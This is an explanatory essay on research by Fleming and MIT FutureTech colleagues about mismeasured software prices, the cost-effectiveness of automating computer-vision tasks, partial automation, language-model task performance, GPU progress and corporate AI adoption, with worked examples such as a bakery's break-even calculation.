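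Companies produce much of their software themselves. An insurer's computing department, for example, builds a claims system for the insurer and never sells it, so the system has no price. The Bureau's index relies largely on the prices of software licences and the wages of programmers and analysts, with an adjustment for productivity. Fleming (2024), in *Enterprise Information and Communications Technology Software Pricing and Developer Productivity Measurement*, argued that the index misses much of what such departments now use, including cloud computing, free open-source programs and developers abroad. The Bureau funded the study.

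Fleming estimated a shadow price, which The Productivity Institute's *Enterprise Information and Communications Technology Software* (2023) defines as a value for something that nobody trades in a market. In simplified form:

change in shadow price = average change in the cost of inputs, weighted by their share of spending − growth in productivity

Suppose half of a department's spending goes on staff, whose pay rises by 4 per cent, and half on cloud services and software, whose prices fall by 6 per cent. Its inputs become 1 per cent cheaper on average. If it also produces 5 per cent more software from the same inputs, the shadow price of that software falls by 6 per cent.

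On this method, Fleming found that software prices fell by 6.4 per cent a year from 2015 to 2021, while the official index fell by 2.0 per cent. The correction raises software's share of real business investment in 2021 from about a fifth to a quarter. The economists David Byrne and Carol Corrado had earlier found falls of 3.5 to 5.5 per cent a year between 1994 and 2014, also faster than the official ones. It therefore seems fairly clear that the official index understates the fall in prices, though the size of the error is less certain. The 2023 working paper put the gap at 6.5 percentage points a year for 2015 to 2020, and the published article, with another year of data, reduced it to 4.4.

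The productivity term is the weakest part of the estimate. Nobody has good data on the productivity of companies' own computing departments, so Fleming used the software industry's productivity instead. He assumed that better methods spread from the industry to these departments as developers share tools and change jobs. In 2021, however, he had argued that knowledge was spreading too slowly from leading firms to the rest. If that is true of software, companies' own computing departments have improved less than the software industry, and their software has become cheaper more slowly than he estimated.

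Even if accepted in full, the correction adds only about 0.1 percentage points a year to US GDP growth. Productivity growth was 1.7 percentage points lower in the 2010s than in the post-war decades, so badly measured software prices can explain only a small part of the slowdown.

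## MIT FutureTech and the cost of automating tasks, to 2026

FutureTech is an MIT research project on the economics of AI and computing. Its director is Neil Thompson, according to MIT News. Fleming was working with Thompson by 2021, when they and two colleagues wrote a research brief on the business case for forecasting demand with AI. It is unclear exactly when Fleming joined FutureTech. A January 2024 paper lists his affiliation as The Productivity Institute, MIT listed him as an affiliate researcher that September, and his 2026 papers list his affiliation as MIT.

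All of these papers are joint work, so their findings are not Fleming's alone. On the three about automation, Thompson is either the only corresponding author or one of two, and Fleming is listed third of five authors, fifth of seven and eighth of nine.

### From exposure to cost

AI exposure measures which tasks AI could technically perform, whatever the cost. Fleming and his IBM colleagues used scores of this kind in 2019. Automation is cost-effective when it costs a firm less than the wages it saves. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) estimated the gap between exposure and cost-effective automation for computer vision, which is software that interprets images.

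Their example is a small bakery with five bakers, each paid $48,000 a year. Bakers look over their ingredients for signs of spoilage, and O*NET data imply that checking food quality makes up about 6 per cent of their work. A camera and a trained model could do it instead. The most the bakery could save is:

5 bakers × $48,000 × 0.06 = $14,400 a year

The researchers estimate the engineering cost of a vision system at $1,765,000 to build and $242,840 a year to maintain. Maintenance alone would cost about 17 times what the bakery would save. An industrial bakery would pay roughly the same for the system but save far more in wages. On these figures, it would need more than 200 bakers to break even over five years, before paying for data and computing. The researchers call the break-even point the minimum viable scale.

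They repeated this comparison across the American economy. From O*NET they picked out 420 tasks that depend on vision, such as inspecting products for defects, and asked people who knew the work how accurate it had to be. They then estimated the cost of a system that accurate over a five-year life and compared that cost with the pay the system would replace in firms of each size. They found that the work worth automating at the costs of the time accounted for 23 per cent of the pay for vision tasks.

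That figure is easy to misread. MIT IDE's *New Research May Calm Some of the AI Job-loss Clamor* (2024) presented it as a quarter of potential tasks "and jobs". Vision tasks account for only 1.6 per cent of pay in American non-farm businesses, so the vision tasks worth automating made up 0.4 per cent of all pay in those businesses.

The engineering cost is the least certain input, because the researchers took it from a case study of one project, which predicted a time series rather than analysing images, and applied it to every task. When they changed one cost assumption at a time, including cutting engineering costs by four-fifths, the share rose to 33 per cent at most. With free data, free computing and only a small engineering team, it reached 49 per cent. Many vision tasks occupy a few people in a small firm for a small part of their time, so even a cheap system costs more than it saves.

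Svanberg and colleagues also compared their measure with unemployment risk by occupation from 2010 to 2020. It explained 10.9 per cent of the variation, compared with 10.7 per cent for the best earlier measure and under 3 per cent for most others. This is weak support for the measure, because few firms used computer vision in those years and the measure may reflect some other feature of the occupations.

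Automation could spread if systems became cheaper or if each one served more firms. If costs fell by 50 per cent a year, the fastest rate the researchers simulated, half of vision tasks would be worth automating by 2026. At 10 per cent a year, the share would still be below half in 2042. If one system could do a task for every firm in the country, the tasks worth automating would account for 88 per cent of the pay for vision tasks. The researchers doubted that this would happen soon, because a supplier would have to persuade thousands of separate firms, many of which won't share their data.

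Fleming, Thompson and Wensu Li described the result for policymakers in Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* (2024). The last mile is the work of fitting a general model to one company's needs. They expected a disruptive first phase, in which firms automate what is already worth automating, and a slower second phase that depends on lower costs or shared systems. In the second phase, they expected AI to eliminate work more slowly than employers already cut jobs, which was about 11 per cent of private-sector jobs a year between 2017 and 2019. New jobs more than replaced those lost in that period.

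MIT IDE listed the 2024 paper again in May 2026. Six months later, Thompson and Damian Saccocio of FutureTech wrote in a Fortune article, *We lead MIT’s FutureTech program on the economics of AI* (Thompson, 2026), that the study covered about 1,000 vision tasks. The group may therefore have extended the study, but the share worth automating was still 23 per cent.

### When AI does part of the task

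The 2024 model allowed a firm only two choices, to replace the worker on a task or to leave the task alone. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) worked out when partial automation, in which AI does part of a task and a person does the rest, is the cheapest option.

The answer depends on how quickly accuracy gets more expensive. The researchers trained an image-recognition model under 80 combinations of data, model size and number of categories, and fitted a curve to the errors. For a task with two possible answers, such as "damaged" or "not damaged", a small system saved about 80 per cent of the labour. A system with four times the data, five times the training steps and a model 20 times larger saved 91 per cent, but took about 100 times as much computation to train. A firm that needs near-perfect results may do better to buy the small system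 and have a person handle the doubtful cases.

To turn accuracy into hours, the researchers measured how much uncertainty the AI removes:

share of labour saved = (uncertainty at the start − uncertainty the AI leaves) ÷ (uncertainty at the start − uncertainty the job tolerates)

A mechanic who has to identify which of 16 equally likely faults a photograph shows needs four yes-or-no questions, each halving the list. If an AI narrows the list to two faults, only one question remains, so the AI has saved three-quarters of the labour, provided the job tolerates no errors. The researchers support this rule with laboratory studies in which people took longer to choose when there were more possibilities. Real work may not follow the rule so closely. For example, a radiologist who is legally responsible for a diagnosis may examine the whole scan again, however short the AI's list is.

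Li and colleagues used a survey of 3,778 people familiar with the occupations to estimate the accuracy each task requires. It asked how often workers get the task wrong, and how often someone who had to guess would get it wrong, "e.g. while blindfolded". They applied the model to the same 420 tasks and found that 10.8 per cent of the exposed pay was worth automating when each firm built its own system. Partial automation accounted for 8.4 percentage points of this and full automation for 2.4. More than 99.99 per cent of firms would automate nothing, because most firms are small.

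The 23 per cent and roughly 11 per cent figures measure different things, so the drop does not show that automation became less attractive between 2024 and 2026. The earlier figure includes all the pay for a task once a system can replace the worker on it, while the later one includes only the visual part of the task, and only the share of that labour the AI saves. For example, a truck driver inspecting a vehicle also listens to the engine, and the newer model excludes that time. The newer model also uses a different cost curve and more recent wages, but its prices for data, computing and engineers come from the 2024 study, so neither figure reflects what AI costs now.

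When firms in the same industry shared a vision system, the share of working time it could automate differed widely between occupations. The share was 24 per cent for airport security screeners, whose tasks involve few categories. For zoologists it was about 6 per cent, all of it partial automation, because identifying an animal can mean choosing among more than 250 species.

Li and colleagues concluded that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run, not just a stage on the way to full automation. Their figures support this only where firms build separate systems. If one system served the whole economy, tasks making up 99.6 per cent of the exposed pay would be worth automating at least partly, and tasks making up 95.8 per cent would be worth automating fully. Whether people keep doing part of this work therefore depends largely on how widely suppliers can share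 a system.

### Sixty thousand ratings

Language models can do many more kinds of work than computer vision can. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models do that work. In a "crashing wave", AI goes quickly from failing at a group of tasks to succeeding at them, so the workers affected have little warning. In a "rising tide", it improves at most tasks together, year by year.

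The researchers took 6,648 tasks from O*NET that involve text and had an AI model write realistic examples of them. They gave the examples to 41 language models released between June 2023 and August 2025. People with experience of each job then rated the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. A score of 7 meant that the work was just good enough for a manager to accept without edits. In the July 2026 version, which draws on more than 60,000 ratings, 60 per cent of answers scored at least 7, and 27 per cent were better than an average worker's.

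The AI models' chance of getting a passing score fell by only about 6.6 percentage points when a task took a person ten times as long. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had found a decline about four times as steep, mainly on software and research tasks. Mertens and colleagues found that errors in the reported task times would have to be implausibly large to explain the difference. They thought it more likely that ordinary office work differs from programming, where one mistake can ruin the result.

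On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from about 60 per cent in the second quarter of 2024 to 70 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. The projection assumes that the odds of success keep growing by the same factor each year. The odds are 1.5 to 1 at 60 per cent and 2.3 to 1 at 70 per cent, so they grew by roughly 42 per cent a year. Five more years at that rate would bring them to nearly 14 to 1, a success rate of 93 per cent. The researchers themselves project 88 to 97 per cent for 2030, depending on the length of the task.

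These numbers are for single answers to prompts that included all the information the model needed. Office workers often have to find that information by searching files or asking colleagues, so the success rates may be too high for real work. But the models could not open files or use other software, and the newest dates from August 2025. Companies now have better models that can open files and use other software.

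Average success across thousands of tasks can also rise smoothly even if AI masters each task abruptly, provided it does so at different times. The researchers found the same gentle slope within many occupational groups, but they tested at most two examples of each task, too few to follow a single task over time. AI could still improve suddenly at the tasks a translator or a claims clerk does.

### Chips and company filings

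In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) measured progress from the mid-2000s to 2025 in the chips that do most AI computing. Computing power doubled every 1.43 years for the low-precision arithmetic common in AI and every 1.67 years for standard precision. Chip prices doubled about every five years. These figures imply that the cost of a given AI calculation fell by nearly 30 per cent a year, somewhat faster than the 22 per cent Svanberg and colleagues had assumed.

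Memory improved more slowly, doubling in size and speed every 3.3 to 3.4 years, so a chip may spend more of its time waiting for data. Del Sozzo and colleagues also calculated that proposed changes to American limits on chip exports could cut the performance gap between restricted and unrestricted chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times.

For *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026), Yang Yu, Fleming and three colleagues used a five-level scale to score what 510 large American companies wrote about AI in their annual reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission between 2016 and 2025. According to MarketScale's *Only 11% of S&P 500 firms have deeply integrated AI*, 11 per cent had built AI deeply into their core business by 2025, and another 10 per cent used it to produce goods or deliver services. Integration had quadrupled since 2022.

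Companies face legal penalties for misleading investors, which makes the filings more reliable than a marketing survey. The filings can still omit everyday use that a company thinks too minor to report. Axios' *Corporate AI adoption is getting real* (2026) reported that Morgan Stanley found measurable benefits at a quarter of companies, while Goldman Sachs found effects in specific uses at 10 per cent of the S&P 500. Adoption was therefore still limited in 2025, but it was growing quickly. If deep integration quadrupled again in three years, it would reach 44 per cent of these companies in 2028, well before the end of the 15 to 30 years that Fleming had allowed in 2022 for full deployment across the economy.

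### Will the change be gradual?

Svanberg and colleagues expected job losses from AI to be "substantial, but also gradual", and Mertens and colleagues thought governments had several years to prepare. Newer estimates of the pace of AI progress weaken both conclusions.

In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, or 92 per cent, compared with 50 per cent in the fastest simulation of 2024. The comparison is inexact because Epoch AI measured the cost of getting answers from a model, while the simulation covered a whole system, including engineers. Cheaper computing alone would not make the bakery's custom system economical, since engineering was most of the cost. But the bakery may no longer need a custom system, because a baker can photograph a sack of flour and ask a general-purpose model about it, with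 no engineers involved. The 2024 argument remains stronger where a model needs private knowledge. For instance, one manufacturer in the group's case studies wanted to identify its own parts from customers' photographs of broken ones.

In November 2026, METR estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mertens and colleagues had measured the trend behind their language-model projection over nearly the same earlier period. They called the projection an upper bound because they expected limits on computing and slower advances in algorithms to hold progress back. If the odds of success have been growing twice as fast since late 2025, the success rate in the example above would reach 93 per cent in the first half of 2028 instead of late 2030. Results from one company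 on well-specified tasks may not apply to ordinary office work, but they are a good reason to stop treating the projection as an upper bound.

Thompson and Saccocio defended the group's view in their Fortune article, without addressing either estimate directly. They conceded that a general-purpose model is far cheaper to start using than a custom vision system. Their main point was that an answer which is right two-thirds of the time still needs checking, and that getting from "usually right" to "reliably right" is often the most expensive step. In simple terms:

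cost with AI = price of the model + cost of review + failure rate × cost of doing the task by hand

A 90-minute task costs $60 if the worker costs $40 an hour. If a model costs 50 cents, checking its answer takes 15 minutes and the worker has to redo the task 30 per cent of the time, the average cost is $0.50 + $10 + $18 = $28.50. A 13-fold fall in the price of the model would save only 46 cents, which supports the argument that the price of AI is not the main obstacle to automation. But using the model would already cut the cost of the task by more than half, so review costs don't explain why a firm would wait to adopt it. The expense of connecting the model to the firm's records and changing how people work is a more likely reason.

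Better reliability matters much more in this example. At a 7 per cent failure rate the total falls to $14.70, most of it for review. If the firm then decides it can stop checking every answer, the cost drops to under $5. Steady improvement in the model could therefore lead to a sudden change in staffing. The timing would depend on how much harm a mistake does, so a firm would stop checking internal summaries long before medical advice.

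The group's argument about scale is harder to defend for language models. In both vision studies, high fixed costs protected most workers because each firm had to build its own system, and most of that protection disappeared when firms shared one. Suppliers of general-purpose models already sell the same system to companies in every industry. Each customer still pays for its own integration and checking, which favours large firms, but customers share the cost of developing the model.
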